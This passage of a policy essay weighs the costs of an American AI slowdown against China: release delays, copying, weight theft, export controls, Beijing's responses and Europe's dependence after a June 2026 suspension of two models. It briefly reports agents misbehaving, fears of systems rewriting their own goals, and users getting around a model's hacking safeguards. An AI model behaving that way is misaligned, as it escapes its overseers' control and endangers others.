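The wait also has to be shorter than the gap for American researchers to keep the better AI assistants. China's newest public models are about as good as American models from seven months earlier. With a 90-day wait, American researchers' AI would still be about four months ahead of their Chinese competitors'. With a nine-month wait, it would be about two months behind, or about level if we add the two months for unreleased American models. American researchers would still have more chips to run it on, so they might not fall behind at once. But as China drew closer, its researchers would get better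 assistants while the Americans kept using nine-month-old ones. A fixed nine-month rule could therefore turn a small Chinese advantage into a growing one, so a government that adopted it would need to shorten the wait as the gap narrowed.

Enforcement is harder than for a cap on chips, because an auditor has to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The Institute for Progress proposes restrictions only after a company crosses a danger threshold. Companies would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. The government would then encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move resources into safer research or wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues add in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any such policy should avoid disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries.

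### Holding finished models back

A release delay affects American research least, and it hinders copying most because Chinese developers cannot query a model that is available only inside the company that built it. They can often get round other defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some resellers also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data.

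ChinaTalk considers a hypothetical case in which copying American models saves China about six months, and American laboratories delay their releases by an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between public Chinese and American models would stay about the same. ChinaTalk concludes that delays would probably preserve the true gap, which includes unreleased American models, and might widen it.

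The copying model used above produces a similar result. Suppose half of China's speed comes from copying public models, and American companies start delaying every release by an extra six months while their research continues at full speed. During the first six months, China makes about five months of progress, so the true gap grows by about one month. A year later it has grown by almost four. If China copied nothing, the true gap would not change. This calculation leaves out anything China learns from stolen models or from researchers who change jobs, since both would continue during the delay.

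To the public, the best Chinese models would appear only about two months behind the best American ones at the end of the first six months, because the better American models would not yet have been released. Politicians who judged by public rankings would conclude that the delay was losing the United States the race, even though its actual lead was growing.

American companies would also lose sales, although ChinaTalk argues that those sales would not necessarily go to their Chinese competitors. Chinese companies had a delay of their own in 2023, when they held models back for three to six months while regulators prepared the first rules for generative AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who recalls the delay in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, says it slowed them down.

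### What ordinary safety laws would cost

Most of the safety bills that legislators debated in 2025 are far milder than any of these measures. That year Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated their cost from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities. He put their annual budgets at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that OpenAI might have to spend $25 million to do similar work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, a thousand times as much.

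People at AI laboratories told Alexander that delay, staff and added complexity would matter more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for demands that might come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2 percent added to its costs, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

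At 13-fold growth a year, the difference amounts to about three days of lead. If Alexander's estimate were five times too low and the burden were 10 percent, the lead would shrink by two weeks. Ten separate laws at 10 percent each would shrink it by four and a half months, so the burden could become serious if legislators kept passing such laws. Alexander's estimate rests on informal conversations and assumes that companies can avoid most of the delay by spending more money. It does not apply to Amodei's much stricter November proposals.

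Alexander thinks even the direction of the effect is uncertain. California's SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, which could help keep out Chinese spies. Chips that reported their location would be harder to smuggle. He worries more about laws such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which burden the hospitals, schools and small businesses that use AI. Such laws could slow adoption, where he thinks China is most likely to win.

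### If China drew level

Parrack argues that the United States would keep an advantage over China even if it lost its lead in models, because at equal capability it could still run about nine times as many copies. These copies would work in the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. In cyber operations, the United States could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

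A slowdown could even increase this advantage. If a company now uses half its chips to serve customers and a cap raises that share to 70 percent, its customers get 40 percent more computing power. Research would slow down while businesses and government offices had more AI to use.

But nine times as many copies do not do nine times as much useful work. Several defenders may all miss a flaw that a single attacker finds. Many American chips also serve foreign customers, and a state cannot easily redirect them. The largest doubt is how well institutions use what they have. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, armed forces take years to absorb AI. This supports Parrack's view that temporarily losing the model lead would be tolerable, but it also means America could waste its surplus of chips.

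### When a short loss becomes permanent

If AI starts to improve itself quickly, the first side to reach that point might never lose its advantage. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this fear spread among Biden administration officials after ChatGPT appeared.

Suppose research becomes ten times as fast once a country reaches a certain level of AI. The United States is 12 months from that level and China is 19 months away. If the United States pauses for six months, it gets there after 18 months, one month before China. That one-month lead is worth ten months of progress at the old speed, while the seven-month lead it would have had without a pause is worth 70. If it pauses for nine months, it gets there after 21 months, two months after China.

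In this example, an advantage in chips could still let the United States catch up. If American research were still 1.9 times as fast as China's at equal capability, it would run at 19 times the old speed, against ten times for China. China would have made 20 months of progress during the two months when only it had the speed-up, and the United States would close that gap in a little over two more months. It would not catch up this way if the speed-up kept compounding, because China would be working much faster than ten times the old speed by the time the United States reached the same capability. Catching up would also not be enough if China used its brief lead to do irreversible damage.

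If half of China's speed came from copying, the United States would still be just ahead when its nine-month stop ended. The danger is therefore real if a stop lasts longer than the lead, but small if it lasts three or four months and ends well before either country reaches the threshold. This is also a reason not to use up the lead early, when the extra months may be worth less.

### Stolen weights and failed export controls

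A spy who copied the best American model would erase the lead in a day, whether or not the Americans had slowed down. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" while laboratories remain so vulnerable to theft, and cites a 2024 RAND report that found they were not on track to withstand attacks by a state. The AI Futures Project makes the same point, and suggests that slowing AI while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

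A pause to improve security preserves the lead over China only if it makes theft much less likely. Suppose there is an even chance that China steals the best model and wipes out a seven-month lead. The expected lead is then 3.5 months. If a three-month pause reduces the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead is 90 percent of four months, or 3.6 months, slightly more than without the pause. If it reduces the chance only to 30 percent, the expected lead falls to 2.8 months. A pause doesn't improve security by itself, but a law could make the pause depend on security work.

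Failed export controls would do more harm than most slowdowns. In the Institute for Progress projections that Alexander cites, smuggling lowers the American advantage in new computing power from 31-fold to tenfold, and generous legal sales lower it to about twofold. If total stocks of computing power eventually reached those ratios, smuggling would shorten the American lead by about five months, and legal sales would shorten it by another seven and a half months. The American advantage in research speed would also shrink, leaving the United States less room to slow down safely.

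The objection is mainly a reason to keep export controls strict during a pause, since a pause does not cause them to fail. A government might still loosen them to please chipmakers or to win concessions from Beijing. Anyone who wants both a slowdown and a secure lead has to prevent that.

### Accidents and extensions

Working at full speed has sometimes led to delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A company that avoided one six-week halt a year by working more carefully could run at 88 percent of its full speed and make the same progress.

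That is a good argument for modest pacing, but Parrack goes further and suggests that pacing may slow the country little or not at all overall. When one company stops, its American competitors keep going, so a halt at OpenAI does not necessarily hold back the best American model. Slower work may also fail to prevent accidents.

Opponents also fear that a temporary pause would be hard to end. Officials might extend it because the safety problem remained unsolved, or because restarting would look reckless. A rule could end the pause automatically when the gap fell to a set level, but the gap is hard to measure. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, points out that China has models that are not public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than it appears. Some estimates put the gap at four months and others at eight, so a cautious government would have to plan for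 four.

Under the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term measure, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps around 1 percent a month. The government could raise the limit if China accelerated and lower it if China adopted similar rules. The project concedes that such judgements are open to pressure from companies and abuse by officials. It expects domestic pacing to provide a year or so of extra time at most.

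Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", the United States will never use a longer lead for safety.

### The jump at the end

The longer a pause lasts, the larger the overhang of chips. If a country's chip stock doubles every year and effective compute normally grows 13-fold, the extra chips are worth the following amounts of progress.

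| Length of a full pause | Chips at the end, compared with the start | Progress the extra chips make possible at once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 months |
| 1 year | 2 times | 3.2 months |
| 2 years | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | 32 times | 16 months |

Only the side that paused gets this jump, because the other side has been using its new chips all along. A six-month pause would therefore shorten the United States' lead by about four and a half months instead of six, once it had trained a model on its larger stock of chips. A company could use the chips to serve customers during the pause and still get the jump by moving them back to research afterward.

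Training data that companies had stockpiled could make the jump larger. The AI Futures Project says unused computing power could feed a very fast acceleration when a slowdown collapses. It considers this a smaller problem for a domestic pause than for an international one that lasts many years. For a long international pause, its *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" between rival powers.

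After a short pause, a government could instead return the chips to research in stages. At 13-fold growth, each doubling of research compute is worth about three months of progress, so a company that could double it only once every three months would spread out most of the jump. It would also regain its lead over China more slowly.

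## How Washington and Beijing read and answer each other

How long an American lead would last depends partly on how Beijing responds to a US slowdown. It could speed up, slow down too, or carry on with plans that never depended on the American pace. Analysts draw two different conclusions about which is likely from China's stated goals and spending.

### Adoption and self-sufficiency

The Chinese government's AI Plus initiative promotes the broad adoption that Kyle Chan described to Congress in April. On a Brookings podcast, he calls Chinese policymakers "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", because they expect AI to change the economy as computers and the internet did, but they are not pursuing AGI.

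Chinese spending roughly fits that description. Chan says in testimony published by Brookings that robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American spenders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The comparison is loose because the fund is only part of what the Chinese state spends, but it does not suggest that the government is paying for a rush to AGI.

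Beijing has a crash programme for chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chinese companies supplied about 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas before 2023 Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of that market.

China's developers are more ambitious than its officials. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, though leading Chinese researchers doubt that they will overtake the Americans soon. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be growing. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, according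 to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The speakers blamed a shortage of chips, so they had some reason to stress their difficulties. But companies seeking money usually avoid saying that they may stay behind, and Zhipu and MiniMax had raised over $1 billion from investors that same week.

### The case that China is racing

American intelligence agencies concluded in their annual threat assessment, published in March, that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. The Chinese government set a similar goal in a 2017 plan. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, so that China needs nobody else while others depend on it. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, traces the technological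 rivalry to opposed aims for the world order. On this view, Beijing would want any technology that gave it more power, so it hardly matters whether Chinese policy documents mention AGI.

Edelman, the former White House official, takes a position between the two. He thinks the word "race" oversimplifies both countries, but that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China". In his view, American politicians often use the idea of a race to justify policies they already favour.

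Part of the disagreement is over what "leader" means. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He calls this encircling the cities from the countryside, after Mao's strategy in the Chinese civil war. If China followed his advice, it would compete hard for leadership without needing the best model. Kuo (2026), in *The China Debate We're Not Having*, cites Jeffrey Ding's term for such a contest, a "diffusion marathon". Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* argues that China already leads among users who need a fairly capable model they can run on their own machines without asking its developer.

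ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the timing in Anthropic's scenarios for 2028. Those scenarios assume that transformative AI will arrive within about two years, so only what happens before then matters. If it takes longer, Beijing's slow work on chips and adoption looks less like settling for second place and more like preparation.

The evidence better supports the adoption reading of China's present policy. That reading gives little reason to expect China to speed up if the United States paused, since Chinese laboratories already seem to work about as fast as their chips allow. But it doesn't suggest that they would stop either, and China's aims could change. If an American pause put the lead within reach, Beijing might decide to pursue AGI.

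### What Beijing fears from AI

Chinese leaders also call AI dangerous, but they often emphasise dangers from the United States. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, published one of his own. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he warned of AI in the hands of "hostile forces", and of "certain nations and organizations" that could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. He cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology. Unlike Amodei, who worries that people will lose control of such systems, Chen is concerned about the Americans who control them now.

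American precautions can add to that worry. In June the American government, citing national security, demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide, according to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the United States was keeping a cyberweapon for itself, which is how a security dilemma starts.

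China has rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI but no comprehensive AI law, though the government said in May that it was speeding up work on one. Its support for open-source AI may be harder to combine with a slowdown. Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai in July, and Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that he called for a "symphony of global cooperation". Even a government willing to slow down would need a way to catch a dangerous model before a company publishes its weights, and Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, in *Kimi and Xi*, ask whether Beijing has one.

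Some Chinese experts share more of Amodei's concerns than their public statements suggest. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected the American calls to slow down, saying "Development is paramount". Yet he accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Amodei wants to slow similar systems. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, but also wanted accident reporting to be compulsory. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said Gao's approach faces a difficulty because developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it.

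### Beijing's reaction to the September essay

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in those remarks.

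The *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, was much blunter. Its editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown once the gap had grown. As evidence, it listed his proposals on chips, distillation and the theft of model weights. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) ("Official Chinese outlet accuses the US") reports that the editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

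Chinese commentators found a contradiction in Amodei's plan. The technology analyst Xiang Ligang said Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) also quotes Amodei as predicting that the measures, if executed well, would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Beijing could therefore see an attempt to hold China back without misreading him.

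Others doubted that any slowdown would happen. The telecom expert Ma Jihua said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports his view that companies calling for a slowdown and officials opposing one both want to preserve the American lead.

Some of this was a stock response. In January 2025, Guo had already accused Washington of misusing export controls to "maliciously suppress" China, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that the two countries could hold "substantive" talks only after Washington proved that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes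 Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Americans usually raise a similar concern about China, asking how they could know that it had slowed down.

### Containment and cooperation

Amodei wants a longer lead over China so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. The steps that would lengthen that lead may also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side if the United States kept restricting China's access to the chips for frontier AI.

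The earlier game between two states shows how either outcome is possible. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, China's expected payoff was 4.8 in an even race but only 2.88 if it had a 20 percent chance of winning. Controls that weaken China therefore make a joint pause, worth 6, more attractive to it. Anthropic's claim that a larger lead gives Washington bargaining power follows this logic.

But a pause might no longer be worth 6 to China. If Washington kept all the controls in place, China would have to stop while behind and could not use the time to stockpile chips. The pause might then be worth little more than the 2 China gets for losing. If it were worth less than 2.88, Beijing would rather race.

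The controls can help bring about a joint pause if Washington is willing to relax some of them in return. They could also help enforce it, since Washington could tighten them again if China cheated. But a plan to widen the US lead for three to five years gives Beijing little reason to expect Washington to relax them.

Supporters of strict controls can reasonably reply that Beijing may refuse to slow down whatever Washington does about chips, in which case relaxing the controls would only help a rival that was still racing. Access to American chips may also not tempt Beijing much, since it told its companies to hold off on buying the H200 when Washington allowed sales. Washington could test both points in talks at little risk if it made any relaxation depend on Chinese steps that it could check.

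Events since September have moved the other way. Amodei's essay had also asked for a crackdown on China's remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 16 November, days before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. The Chinese Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" the next day and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule gives Americans who want a slowdown more time, but to Beijing it looks like the first half of the sequence that the *Global Times* had described.

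### Whether any lead feels large enough

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the obstacle to pacing is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have repeatedly trailed American ones in tests, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She calls their reasons the "but China" bundle, and thinks people who give them mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, raw resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the general pattern.

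Americans who fear a Chinese surge often point to researchers who went home, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's Yao. Qian responds by citing the survey that found most Chinese-origin researchers staying at American institutions. People of Chinese origin also made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. But the survey covers people who had already emigrated, so it doesn't measure how many younger researchers never left, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the best are staying in China.

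China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though its industry uses almost two-thirds of that. Qian's point about the shortage of chips rebuts the claim that electricity will speed China up, but a lack of electricity could still slow the United States down. Chan told Congress that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that American data centres will need about 9 percent of US electricity by 2030. About 80 percent of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. Still, if American chips have to wait for a power connection, the American lead in usable compute is smaller than a count of chips suggests.

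The Chinese state can collect a lot of information about its citizens, but Qian doubts that this helps much with frontier models. Companies keep the contents of apps such as WeChat to themselves and have little incentive to share. Bulk text also matters less than it did. She cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026. Training after pretraining needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is at an early stage. Robots may be an exception, because Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for them.

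Statements by American officials give Qian some support. The same Brookings podcast plays clips of Trump saying that America leads "by a lot", Bessent saying that China is "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that America "cannot lose". The officials who were confident about the lead did not conclude that America could give up some of it.

Some people also gain from the fear of China getting ahead. Transformer, drawing on a paper written with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces how American technology companies have used this fear since 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". The article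 suggests that such claims may misrepresent China's actual priorities. A company's motive is a reason to check its warning against other evidence, though it does not make the warning false.

The best argument against Qian is that wanting a larger lead can be reasonable. A six-month pause, three months to restart research and a two-month margin for errors in measuring the gap would together require an 11-month lead, if China would not slow down without American models to copy. That is more than the public gap of four to eight months and near the top of Amodei's range. The gap can also shrink quickly. Before Kimi K3 appeared in July, many Americans thought they were pulling away from China, and Aqib Zakaria of Schneider and colleagues' podcast said the model had shattered "that illusion". Government testers then found K3 well behind on cyber tasks, so the alarm went too far, but it was a reasonable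 response to a real advance.

Qian's argument still has force against people who cannot say how large a lead over China they want. A demand for the largest possible lead can never be satisfied, so China will always be a reason not to slow down. A specific target, such as 11 months, lets people check whether it has been met and challenge the calculation behind it.

### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival before. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy made an issue of the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. Declassified intelligence estimates show how mistaken this fear was.

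| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, February 1960 (forecast for mid-1961) | 140 to 200 |
| American estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. Satellite photographs did much to correct it.

Uncertainty about Chinese models is much smaller. Anyone can download and test most of the leading ones, and the estimates differ by a factor of about two. Americans also believe that they are ahead this time. The comparison fits better for what outsiders can't test, such as unreleased models, smuggled chips and Beijing's intentions. Boasts can mislead here too, as Khrushchev's did. The *Global Times* now cites a Stanford figure that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7 percent. A reader in Washington could take that as proof that America has no time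 to spare, even though Chinese researchers say at home that they may be years from catching up.

Correcting the numbers did not end the missile race, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. If AI is similar, measuring the gap better could calm some fears, but it would not be enough to slow governments down when other interests kept them going.

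### Whether one side's pace has changed the other's

There is more evidence that the two countries speed each other up than that either has ever slowed because the other did. The clearest case is in semiconductors, where China had planned since 2014 to become a leader. Chan says that the American restrictions on Huawei and the wider controls of 2022 and 2023 greatly accelerated that effort. Chinese policy has also spurred the United States. After China's 2017 plan, American defence officials called for closer work with technology companies, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some of that increase would probably have come anyway as the technology improved.

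When one side has held back, the other has mostly not followed. Chinese companies delayed models in 2023 to wait for new rules, while American developers kept releasing theirs. In late 2026 Amodei and Altman said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. The advisers in Hong Kong replied that China should not slow its own industry without good reason.

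That exchange is a weak test of what Beijing would do in a real pause. The American slowdown was recent and partial, outsiders could not measure it, and it coincided with the new rule on rented chips. The advisers also do not decide policy. If Moonshot or Z.ai now releases its next model late, a lack of chips will explain the delay at least as well as a wish to match American restraint. There is no good evidence that Chinese companies sped up in response, though two or three months would be too short to see it.

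Washington and Beijing have matched each other's concessions when they negotiated them. In 2025 they agreed to a truce that lowered the very high tariffs between them, and after their September summit they announced a dialogue on AI risks. The truce expires in January 2027, and Beijing says the November chip rule contradicts what the two leaders agreed.

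## Where Europe stands and what a pause would change for it

The United States and China have arranged their AI dialogue without Europe, which has no frontier AI developer. A pause that the two countries agreed on, or that the United States imposed alone, would still affect European companies, because the best models they can buy are American. It would also affect Britain, which is outside the European Union (EU) and runs one of the best-known public institutes for testing AI.

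### Computing power, money and models

Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, down from 6 to 7 percent in early 2025, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. China has about 11 percent. Europe 2031 expects China's share to grow to around 15 percent by 2031, Europe's to stay about the same, and the United States to have just under 70 percent.

Europeans may control even less than 5 percent of computing power. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the same figure for computing power hosted in Europe, and American companies own some of the data centres there. Worldwide, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

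These shares imply that the five companies have about 14 times as much compute as Europe. At the growth rate used earlier for the American lead over China, a factor of 13 per year, Europe is about a year behind (ln(14)/ln(13) = 1.03 years). The true lag could be longer, because Europe's chips are divided among many owners, or shorter, because European developers can learn from American models and download Chinese ones.

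No European model has come close to first place recently. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on the same index. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* lists one each for France and Britain, but it is a secondhand summary and gives China 31 instead of 30. The counts are at best a rough guide to quality, because Epoch AI picks the models by hand for reasons such as record results or many citations (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

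The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known AI developer. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, said in June that it had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. His judgement does not cover anything Mistral has released since.

Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The EU's main response is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. The plan is worth €30 billion over several years, roughly an eighth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone.

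Most of that money is not yet certain. The European Commission, the EU's executive, offers up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the amount committed at only about €1 billion. Her figure probably reflects the first phase of the tender, in which the EU would pay at most €100 million each for four smaller projects and €200 million each for three larger ones, a total of €1 billion. It would pay up to €4 billion more in the second phase.

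If companies completed all seven gigafactories at the minimum size, the sites would together have about 24 times as many top processors as Europe's most powerful public AI centre has now. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each of the four smaller projects must have three times as many as that centre, and each of the three larger ones at least four times as many. But bidding was due to close only on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Builders would have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start operating, so some sites might not open until mid-2029. The chips would still be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them.

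Europe's JUPITER supercomputer is among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second machine of the same class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). However, the global supercomputer ranking is a poor measure of AI capacity, because it is based on scientific computing tests and AI companies seldom enter their clusters.

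*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) identifies a lack of capital as Europe's main obstacle, followed by slow power connections, a small and fragmented stock of chips, and the difficulty of getting member states to agree on a site. The paper examines distributed training, which spreads one training run over several data centres, as a way around the last three problems. Europe's private plans depend on a few very large projects. AI World counts 101 known AI computing projects in Europe, and the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity.

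### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026 Europeans lost access to the two best American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Anthropic switched them off worldwide in response to a US order restricting foreign nationals' access. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

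Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method for doing so had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

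Americans regained access first. On 26 June the US government allowed a select group of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, which makes it better at finding weaknesses in software. American organisations could therefore use it to repair their systems, while European ones could not.

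In the same month, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

The suspension is good evidence that Washington can cut Europe off, but weaker evidence of how much that would hurt. The two models were days old, so few companies could have depended on them, and Americans lost Fable 5 as well. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* notes that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Ballesteros, in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, cites reporting that officials were not targeting Europe in particular and chose a rule about foreigners because it was a quick legal way to force a wider stop. A longer suspension of models that hospitals and factories already relied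 on would be far more damaging, and Geiping warns that it could seriously harm the European economy.

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the order still applied to British citizens because it covered every foreign national. Britain can learn a lot about American models through the institute, but the institute's work doesn't give Britain a right to keep using them.

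### Lithography, a large market and the AI Act

Europe's strongest leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. ASML depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Europe 2031 calculates that half of the world's EUV capacity could in theory produce enough AI chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of computing power between 2026 and 2031. Europe is on course to have 21 gigawatts by 2031, about 5 percent of that.

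A European embargo on ASML's machines would be an awkward way to slow AI because it would shift the balance towards China. China already cannot buy the machines, so the embargo would mainly hurt Taiwan and the American companies that buy its chips. It would not stop factories from using the machines they already have, and it would leave Europe with fewer chips for its own data centres. Washington could also retaliate, since the machines contain American parts.

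The lithography machines would be more useful as part of an agreement that both the United States and China had accepted. In Mint, three Berkeley professors list lithography controls among the measures that could sustain a global pause. Ballesteros, more modestly, wants Europe to have enough leverage that those it depends on also depend on it. She counts Dutch lithography among the things the United States depends on.

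Europe can also set conditions for access to its large market, mainly through the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The Commission can demand information from developers and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawing a dangerous model would protect Europeans from some of its uses, but it would not stop an American company from training the model, selling it elsewhere or using it to build the next one.

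A 2026 package of amendments, the Omnibus, postponed the act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. The delay gives European companies more time to adopt AI without the extra burden, but it has little effect on the speed of frontier research, because these duties mostly concern how people use AI.

### If American companies slow down

European customers would lose little if American companies only stopped training better models, since they would still have access to the current ones. A cap that moved American chips from research to serving customers might even make AI cheaper for Europeans.

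A release delay could be worse for Europe if Washington decided who got early access, as it did in June. An American bank might use a new model to repair its software months before a European bank could try it. The European bank would be safe from attacks using such a model only as long as nobody stole it and no Chinese developer matched it.

Whether European developers would catch up is a separate question. The table assumes that Europe starts 12 months behind the United States and five months behind China, which is seven months behind the United States. It also assumes that any of the three that does not pause moves at full speed, without copying the others.

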